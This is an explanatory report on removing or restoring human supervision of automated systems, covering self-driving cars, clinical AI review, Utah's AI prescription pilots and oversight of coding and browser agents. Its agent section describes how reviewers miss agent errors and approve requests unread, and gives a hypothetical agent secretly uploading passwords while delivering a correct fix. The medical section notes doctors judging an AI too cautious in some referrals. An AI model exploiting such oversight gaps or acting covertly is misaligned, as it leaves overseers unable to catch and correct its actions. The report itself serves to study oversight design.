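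Still, much of the cost came from making the cars safe. A Level 3 car has to keep driving for several seconds after something breaks, so it needs backup steering, brakes and power. WardsAuto reports that these backups are the main things Mercedes would have to add to its newest Level 2 cars to reach Level 3. The speed limits also reduced the danger but made the product much less useful. So Level 3 was unprofitable at the speeds where carmakers were willing to let drivers look away, and a carmaker could easily have made it more attractive by accepting more risk.

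Mercedes has given conflicting accounts of what comes next. Georges Massing, its head of driver assistance, told Dickmann (2026) in June, "we are not giving up on Level 3", and described a version that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. In November, Motor1's *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains* reported that Jörg Burzer, the chief technology officer, thought Drive Pilot had come too early. Mercedes would improve its Level 2 system and then go directly to Level 4, which Burzer expected in production cars only after 2030. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* compares these statements and concludes that the company has changed its priorities without clearly giving up Level 3.

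### When the lower level is more dangerous

A Mercedes or BMW owner who moves from Level 3 to Level 2 has to supervise more than before. If Level 2 drivers are as unprepared to intervene as the critics cited by InsideEVs believe, a carmaker that returns to Level 2 to save money may put a less safe system on the road.

Suppose, for illustration, that a Level 3 car needs its driver once every 10,000 miles and the driver fails to take over properly 1 per cent of the time, causing harm once per million miles. If its Level 2 replacement needs the driver once every 1,000 miles and the failure rate stays the same, it causes harm ten times per million miles. A Level 2 car with good driver monitoring might do better. BMW's replacement system, for example, won't set off from a traffic light if its camera detects that the driver isn't watching the road.

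The same difficulty arises when supervision is the problem. If drivers respond too slowly to a Level 3 car's alerts, the maker can't solve this by asking them to watch the road for the whole journey, since the experiments on monitoring suggest that many won't. The maker could instead return to Level 1, where the driver is busy steering, or move up to a car that stops safely by itself. Google moved to a higher level after its employees stopped watching the road. If the drivers are test staff, a company can first try retraining, shorter shifts or a second employee in each car.

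Some failures happen too fast for a supervisor to stop. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, gives the example of a heating technique that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. A technician sent back to supervise that machine would be exposed to the danger without being able to react in time. The laboratory should instead limit the energy available, restrict the machine to milder experiments or switch it off.

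Switching off an automated system can also cause harm if people then do the task worse. On Waymo's own figures, a suspension that moved a million miles of its rides into ordinary cars would lead to about three more injury crashes. This is a strong argument against suspending a whole fleet over a minor fault. It is a weak argument for keeping cars on the road with a fault like Cruise's, because the fleet's past crash rate doesn't show how often a newly discovered fault will hurt someone.

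A company should return a system to a lower level of automation only if it has tested that arrangement and found it safer. If no such arrangement exists, the company should shrink the operational domain, slow the machine down or stop it.

### Skills that fade

A person who takes over from a machine has to be able to do the task, but may have had little chance to practise it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had begun using software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers measured how often the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when working without the software.

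In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

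But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so something else may have changed. The centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully after growing used to the software's help. If so, they might recover quickly once they worked without it every day, though the study didn't test this.

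The result is serious enough for a hospital to check its own doctors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, it would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the software was installed and 820 from after. A doctor who did ten unaided examinations a week would take more than a year and a half to complete the second 820. Hospitals therefore have to pool results from several doctors or use recorded test cases, and measure the starting level before they install the software.

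In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. Its analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and it warned that constant use of automatic systems does not reinforce manual skills. A pilot who follows this advice returns to a lower level of automation for part of an ordinary flight, with the autopilot still available. The alert is guidance based on a trend, so it doesn't establish how much of the increase came from automation or how many hours of practice are enough.

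Some flying skills fade more than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a fallback test should include working out what has gone wrong as well as handling the controls.

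The US Navy famously went back to physical throttles, but this is weak evidence about lost skill. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. While dividing steering and throttle between two touchscreen stations, the crew had moved the steering to another station by mistake and believed the steering had failed. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which crews had strongly preferred in surveys.

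The Navy changed the controls without lowering the level of automation, because a sailor decides the speed and sets it with either kind of throttle. The NTSB blamed insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures, and attributed both to poor oversight by the Navy. The sailors had never properly learned the new controls, so they had no skill to lose. A survey of what crews prefer also doesn't measure how many collisions the new throttles will prevent. The case shows that a person can have full authority over a machine and still lose control of it, so a company that plans to return control to people should test the controls as well as the people.

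### Writing the rules in advance

After a crash, managers have to weigh lost income and bad publicity against a danger they don't yet understand. Cruise's leaders did this badly, and others might too. A company can reduce the pressure by deciding beforehand what will trigger a return to a lower level, who can order it, and what has to happen before the system can move back up. Two schemes published in 2026 set rules like these for AI systems.

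Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, who work for the software company Pheo, grade an AI agent separately on each kind of task. The agent begins by observing. It then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, moves on to outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally works alone while a person handles exceptions. The scheme depends mainly on the correction rate:

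correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ outputs in the window

The agent returns to a lower level automatically, without anyone's authorisation, if its correction rate rises above a set limit or its inputs become too unlike those it has handled before. To be promoted again, it must meet all the conditions for its original promotion, and a person must then give a new authorisation. Its correction rate must be below a separate limit and lower than it was three windows earlier, where a window is a fixed number of consecutive outputs. If the company has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough outputs must pass that too.

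Suppose an agent drafts contracts in windows of 100, with a promotion limit of three corrections per window and a demotion limit of eight. Its lawyer corrects nine drafts in one window, then six, four and two in the next three. The lawyer can now promote the agent. If she later corrects nine drafts in a window, the agent returns to the lower level immediately.

A low correction rate can also mean that the lawyer has stopped reading carefully. If she catches only half the errors, two corrections mean that about four drafts were wrong. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem and recommend occasionally inserting known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them. The problem gets worse once the agent works alone, because a person who handles only exceptions will correct few outputs however bad the rest are. The company would need to keep checking a random sample. The promotion rule is also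 flawed, because an agent with no corrections three windows ago can't improve on that and so can never qualify. Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested how to score and restore the quality of outputs, not the rules for promotion and demotion.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a simpler scheme for its automated laboratories. A system moves from constant human monitoring to working alone within strict limits only after a run of operations without incident, typically hundreds. Any safety incident or breach of a limit sends it down a level automatically. It can start to advance again only after staff have found the root cause and verified the fix.

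Hundreds of operations may be too few to show that incidents are rare enough. By the zero-event rule, 300 operations without an incident show with 95 per cent confidence only that the incident rate is below one in 100. That limit may be acceptable for spilled samples but not for toxic releases. The people monitoring those operations may also have prevented some incidents.

Both schemes make demotion easier than promotion, which is sensible where a mistaken demotion wastes some time but a mistaken promotion can injure someone. After a demotion, an agent could meet Weber and Taneja's formal conditions through a run of easy tasks, without anyone finding out why it had failed. *Safe-SDL* requires an explanation but doesn't specify how much new evidence the corrected system needs. A developer should require both an explanation of the failure and a specified amount of new evidence.

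Setting the limits also requires calculation. The service of 50 robotaxis in the earlier example is allowed at most two injury crashes per million miles, and its first approval covers 500,000 miles. The table shows the chance that it would be demoted within that distance under three possible rules.

| Demote after | If the service just meets its limit | If it is as bad as average human drivers | If it is ten times worse than its limit |
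|---|---|---|---|
| 2 injury crashes | 26% | 59% | Over 99% |
| 3 injury crashes | 8% | 32% | Over 99% |
| 4 injury crashes | 2% | 14% | 99% |

All three rules would catch a terrible service. Waiting for four crashes would usually miss a service twice as dangerous as the company promised, while acting after two would often demote an acceptable one. If the company has kept its test drivers, a false alarm means only a few weeks of wages and delay, so acting after two is the better choice. Counting crashes is still too slow for a fault like Cruise's, which needs a rule that applies after a single event.

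The company could write its rules as follows. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Trigger | Automatic response | What the company must show before it reverses the response |
|---|---|---|
| A car injures someone because of a fault that other cars may share, or moves with a person trapped | All cars stop in safe places, and none drives itself until engineers understand the fault | Engineers have found the cause, and the corrected software passes simulations of the event and 1,000 variations of it |
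| A second injury crash within 500,000 miles | Test drivers return to every car within a day | Reviewers have examined both crashes, and the service meets its full safety bar again |
| Test drivers miss more than 1% of staged failures | Supervised driving stops | Retrained staff pass a new test with failures they have not seen |
| Staff take longer than ten minutes to stop the fleet in a drill | The fleet shrinks by half | Staff pass two drills at the busiest time of day |

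The safety officer on duty can order any of these responses without asking a manager, and nobody whose pay depends on the number of rides can overrule her. Within 24 hours, the company sends the regulator a written description of any injury and the full recording, including whatever the car did after the first impact. Only the safety board, with its outside member voting, can approve a return to driverless service. Even then, the company starts with a few cars and a new mileage limit, because the corrected software has not yet driven without supervision.

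## The decision in medicine: removing the clinician's review

A radiologist who checks a computer's reading of a scan has an easier job than the driver of a Level 2 car. The image doesn't move, she can look at it for several minutes, and she can ask a colleague. A hospital can also remove her review for one kind of case and keep it for the rest. But she may accept the computer's mistakes or overrule it when it is right, so the hospital has to test how well she supervises it before relying on her.

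### Levels for clinical AI

Medicine has several scales of automation. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the billing codes American doctors use, sorts software into three kinds. Assistive software detects something, such as a spot on a scan. Augmentative software also measures or analyses it. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself. The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels by what the doctor must do. At the first level, the doctor has to act before anything happens. At the second, the software starts the process but gives the doctor a chance to override it. At the third, the doctor has to step in on her own initiative to stop it.

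In *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (2024), Stade, Stirman and colleagues propose three stages for psychotherapy, which they compare to the automation of cars and illustrate with a standard talking treatment for insomnia.

| Stage | What the AI does | What the therapist does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Asks the patient about last week's sleep and fills in the diary | Runs the session | Supervising the AI adds work |
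| Collaborative | Summarises the diary and drafts a new sleep schedule | Checks and adapts the draft before discussing it with the patient | A busy therapist may not check it |
| Fully autonomous | Delivers the whole course of treatment | Nothing, at least at first | The AI may miss a patient at risk of suicide |

The collaborative stage combines two different jobs for the therapist. In one, she reviews each message before the patient receives it, so nothing goes out while she is busy. In the other, she monitors a chatbot's conversation with the patient and takes over when necessary, so the conversation continues even when she isn't watching. A clinic choosing between them should treat them as separate levels of automation.

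Stade and colleagues think structured treatments, such as the one for insomnia, may become autonomous sooner than those that depend on open-ended questioning. They also leave open whether full automation is a suitable goal for mental healthcare, and they think assistive and collaborative systems may be more appropriate in the short and medium term.

### Testing the doctor as a supervisor

Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists would notice wrong advice about mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded how suspicious each one looked. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

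| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. But 12 errors in 40 is a very high rate for a product a hospital would buy. The study also measured how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, rather than how they work with a real tool over months. A more reliable tool would mislead readers less often, though they might trust it more.

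A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false alarms affect readers. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience seems to help, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

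Doctors can also rely too little on an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI estimated the probability that a patient had various conditions. Its predictions were more accurate than those of most of the radiologists, but showing them to radiologists did not improve performance on average, a result that *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, a mistake the researchers call automation neglect. Seeing the clinical history did improve their assessments.

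These results are compatible. A radiologist may defer to a single suggested answer but discount a probability, and her response may vary from day to day. Hospitals therefore need to measure how often their own staff accept the AI's errors and how often they overrule it when it is right.

Records from daily practice show how supervision changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who interpreted more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Some rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all.

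The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled over the same period, the sort of pressure Stade and colleagues worry about. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but too many other things affect mortality for it to reveal a modest number of missed clots. A hospital could distinguish between the two explanations by having other radiologists read a sample of the same scans without seeing the AI's result.

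### When a doctor makes the result worse

Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The doctor corrects a share *w* of its wrong answers but overturns a share *r* of its right ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

combined accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

Suppose a doctor corrects 60 per cent of the AI's errors and overturns 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, she adds 12 percentage points and loses four, so the pair reaches 88 per cent. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, she adds three points and loses almost five, so the pair does worse than the AI alone. This doctor improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 92 per cent of the time.

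As the AI improves, the clinician has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that she might wrongly overrule. She can keep adding value only by becoming more selective about when she overrules it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions better, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

Accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary second scan as equally bad, so a doctor who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if she catches the most dangerous errors. She may also know facts that the AI lacks, such as a recent operation that explains a shadow on the lung.

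### Devices that work without review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in 2018. The device, IDx-DR, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives the result without a doctor looking at the pictures.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the device in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, and compared the device's results with those of a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images. They decided in advance that the device had to exceed 85 per cent sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and 82.5 per cent specificity (the share of people without the disease whom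 it clears). It achieved 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity.

The device misses about one case in eight, but it is acceptable for it to work alone because the developers limited its task. The software answers a single question about a defined group of patients, using a specified camera. Everyone with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, and patients whose photographs are too poor to read also need an examination. Patients with a negative result should come back in a year, and since retinopathy usually develops slowly, many missed cases can still be caught in time. This later examination would be useless as a fallback for a fast-moving disease, or for patients who never return.

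ChestLink, chest X-ray software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a different kind of limit. It obtained European certification in 2022 to issue reports without a radiologist, but only for X-rays on which it finds no abnormality. All other X-rays go to a radiologist, so the software never has to diagnose what is wrong with a patient.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones, only one of which the researchers classed as critical. A hospital could therefore have automated about 8 per cent of its X-rays. Clearing so few keeps the number of missed abnormalities low but limits how much work the software saves. These hospitals had many sick patients, so a clinic that mostly examines healthy people could automate a larger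 share.

In both systems, a clinician reviews a case only if the software flags it as doubtful. If the software is confident but wrong, no clinician sees the case. Developers should therefore test how often it clears sick patients as well as how often it refers cases.

### Dividing the cases between doctor and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiologist experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol set out an alternative to joint reading in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). They propose three ways to separate the roles:

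- The AI goes first, for example by collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI sorts the cases. It reports the straightforward ones by itself, and radiologists read the complex ones.

The third changes the supervisor's job most. A radiologist reads a smaller set of scans with more disease in it, instead of looking for rare errors among thousands of normal scans that the AI has already read correctly. This should make it easier to stay alert. She also practises reading without help, a skill worth protecting because doctors' unaided performance fell in the Polish colonoscopy study.

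Liability is one obstacle to removing the clinician's review. If a radiologist signs every report, an injured patient knows whom to sue. If software clears a scan alone and misses a tumour, the hospital may blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer may blame the hospital for using the wrong scanner. Insurance and a contract can settle this in advance. Putting a doctor's name on the report when she never saw the scan is a worse solution, because it makes her responsible for an error she had no chance to prevent.

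Rare diseases are a harder problem. If a disease appears once in 100,000 scans, a trial with 10,000 scans has a 90 per cent chance of including no case, and then even an excellent result wouldn't show whether the software can detect it. Radiologists miss rare diseases too, but they can notice that something looks odd without knowing what it is. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the software on collected examples of rare diseases and by making it refer any scan unlike its training data to a radiologist, but they can't list every disease in advance.

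Patients and equipment also change. Software that performed well in one city may do worse in a hospital with older patients or a new scanner. If radiologists no longer read the scans it clears, they may not notice, and the hospital then has to look for later diagnoses among the cleared patients, which can take years.

The largest trials so far have been in breast screening, but they have removed only part of the human review. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and that radiologists did 44 per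 cent fewer readings.

The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a more convincing test than the number found at screening, since some of those found might never have caused harm. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial is good evidence for replacing the second reader in most cases, but it didn't test removing the first, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

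In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women. Radiologists using AI detected 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so their choice of cases may explain some of the difference. The AI also supervised the radiologists. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted her to look again. Software suits this supervisory role because the role requires constant attention to rare errors.

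### Ten thousand scans

A hospital can compare full review, divided reading and no review before it changes anything. Suppose, for illustration, that it scans 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer and 9,900 don't.

- A doctor has 88 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. As in the radiologist experiment, seeing the AI's advice makes no difference on average.
- The AI working alone has 90 per cent sensitivity and 93 per cent specificity.
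- For divided reading, the hospital sets the AI to clear only the safest-looking scans. At this setting it refers 97 per cent of the cancers and clears 60 per cent of the healthy scans. A doctor reads the other 4,057 without seeing the AI's advice.

The last column assumes that a new scanner makes the AI worse. Sensitivity falls to 70 per cent when the AI works alone and to 90 per cent when it only clears safe-looking scans. Under full review, the AI's poor advice lowers the doctor's sensitivity to 80 per cent.

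| Arrangement | Scans a doctor reads | Cancers missed | False alarms | Cancers missed with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 12 | 495 | 20 |
| Divided reading, doctor performs as before | 4,057 | 15 | 198 | 21 |
| Divided reading, doctor's sensitivity rises to 92% | 4,057 | 11 | 198 | 17 |
| No review | 0 | 10 | 693 | 30 |

With no review, the hospital misses the fewest cancers while the AI works as expected, but it has the most false alarms and is the most vulnerable to the new scanner. Divided reading removes almost 60 per cent of the doctor's work. If she reads no better than before, the hospital misses three more cancers than with full review, because the AI clears three cancers and she misses the same share of the rest.

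To match full review, the radiologist has to reach a sensitivity of about 91 per cent on the scans she still reads. She might, because she has more time for each scan and cancer is more than twice as common among them. But she won't have that extra time if the hospital responds to the lighter workload by dismissing half its radiologists. The calculation also assumes that the three cancers the AI clears are no harder for a doctor to see than the others. If she would have missed all three anyway, divided reading misses no more cancers than full review, even at her old sensitivity.

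A hospital with these results should probably choose divided reading only after measuring how well its doctors read the referred scans. It should also return to full review whenever it installs a new scanner, until it has tested the AI on that scanner's images.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing the removal of a doctor's review from a different task, renewing prescriptions that a doctor has already written. A company called Doctronic uses AI to do this. The state's AI office can suspend particular rules for a limited trial. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

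Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in his health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. If the information conflicts or suggests a complication, the AI must refer him to a doctor, and he can ask for one at any point.

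The original plan reduced the doctor's role in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The second phase is a much bigger change than the third. A doctor who reviews a renewal afterwards can stop a dangerous drug before the 90 days are up, but she may be too late to prevent the first dose.

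The agreement originally covered 192 medicines, from vitamin E to blood thinners. Under the original rule, Doctronic could have passed the first phase with 250 renewals of mostly low-risk drugs, then begun renewing blood thinners with a doctor checking only afterwards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The state also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Even 250 prescriptions without a serious error would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of serious errors is below 1.2 per cent.

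TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. The table converts the doctors' responses into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720 requests) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information |
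| Refer to a doctor (280 requests) | 193 | 87, because the doctor thought the AI was too cautious |

Without review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have been renewed even though a doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Many of those patients would not have been harmed. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no worse than a minor-to-moderate risk, though it was rating its own system.

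Another weakness of the agreement rate is that the doctors judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might approve the renewal without knowing anything was missing. Doctors who have approved hundreds of good recommendations may also read the next one less carefully. The state could test for both problems by having some patients speak to a second doctor who hasn't seen the AI's notes, and by inserting cases with known errors.

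Doctronic's proposal lists agreement with doctors as a measure but sets no figure for it. Another Utah company, Legion, has stricter terms. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with its AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall well short of both thresholds, though the two companies may count disagreement differently.

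In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic trial. It objected that the state had not consulted it and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the concern about immediate errors but does little to address what happens once the review ends. The limit on renewals before a patient must see a clinician addresses the board's point about outdated treatment more directly.

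Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar cited by TechTarget, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. The state currently responds that every prescription carries a supervising doctor's licence, patients can still sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. Mello also warned that a company might greatly change its software after the state had accepted it. A new version should have to pass the first phase again, at least for the drugs that can do the most harm.

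A doctor still had to approve every Doctronic renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The trial has therefore tested an AI that advises doctors and has not yet produced evidence about one that works without them.

The same month, Nolla Health began a trial in which AI prescribes acne treatments to patients who have never had them. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then check at least 10 per cent each month. Nolla has the shorter supervised stage, even though starting a treatment is usually harder than renewing one. That is defensible because its AI can prescribe only eight creams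 and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that any AI can meet the standards that should be required for practising medicine alone.

Monthly sampling is a weak replacement for full review when errors are rare. Suppose Doctronic renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them contain a serious error. A random 5 per cent sample has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten. Doctors would learn more by reviewing every renewal of a high-risk drug, sampling the rest, and checking whether patients went to hospital soon after a renewal.

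Utah can end a trial at any time, but Doctronic's proposal doesn't specify an error rate at which doctors would go back to reviewing renewals in advance. The state should set that rate for each group of medicines before the second phase begins. For blood thinners, a single serious injury from an error that could recur should be enough to bring back advance review. Doctronic already has to employ doctors to handle referrals, so it could restore their review of one group the same day and leave the other groups unchanged.

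## The decision for AI agents: removing human approval

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, for example by running code, searching the web or sending email. Each use of a tool is a tool call. An engineer supervising an agent may get dozens of different requests in an afternoon, from reading a file to deleting a database. A doctor reviewing Doctronic's renewals, by contrast, makes the same kind of decision each time, and the prescription waits until she decides. Programmers supply most of the evidence on supervising agents, since software engineering accounts for nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models.

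### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. It treats the level as the designer's decision, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The last column of the table adds a rough comparison with driving, which isn't part of the paper's scheme.

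| User's role | Division of work | Control the user must have | Example from 2025 | Nearest driving level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps when he asks | Starting or approving every action | Microsoft Copilot | Level 1 |
| Collaborator | Both plan and both do part of the work | Taking over at any point | OpenAI's Operator | Level 2, loosely |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research | None |
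| Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something serious | Approving or refusing, and choosing what needs approval | Devin, a coding agent | Level 3 |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays a video game | Level 4 or 5 |

An approver can do other work until the agent contacts him, just as a Level 3 driver can until the car does. This depends on the agent recognising which actions are serious enough to ask about, as a Level 3 car has to recognise the edge of its operational domain. Feng and colleagues warn that this may be hard for an agent to do reliably. A consultant can ask for changes but may be unable to take over, like a passenger giving directions to a taxi driver, so his role has no counterpart on the driving scale.

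Other scales are closer to the levels used for driving. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has levels from 0 to 5, and a Level 3 agent may ask a person to take over. Writers disagree about whether the top level exists yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues name two systems at the observer level, the top of their scale. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions. An agent that plays a game without help is at the top of Feng's scale, while on one scale in the survey, a system is fully autonomous only if it can perform all tasks without oversight.

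### Ways to supervise an agent

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how programmers handle permission requests, cites interviews that identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Many coding agents also ask the user to approve individual actions.

- If the user approves each action, he sees every deletion before it happens and can prevent any error he notices. He may have to read hundreds of commands.
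- If he approves the plan, he can object to the agent's definition of a customer who has left. He won't see a command that deletes the wrong accounts.
- If he watches and interrupts, he can stop the agent halfway, after some accounts have gone.
- If he reviews the log afterwards, he can repair the damage only if the company kept a backup.

A programmer has to check the agent's actions as well as its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of those actions may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could upload a file of passwords while fixing a bug and still deliver a correct fix.

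Reviewing an agent's log is difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. Participants in the first study all worked for a large technology company and knew about agents. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve serious actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza and side dishes believed a log that listed three items added to the cart, when the browser showed only two.

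The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by how much users like it.

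### What users approve

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. Most individual requests are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The approval rate alone therefore can't show how many users had stopped reading the requests.

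In its earlier study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets both differences as a change from approving actions to monitoring them.

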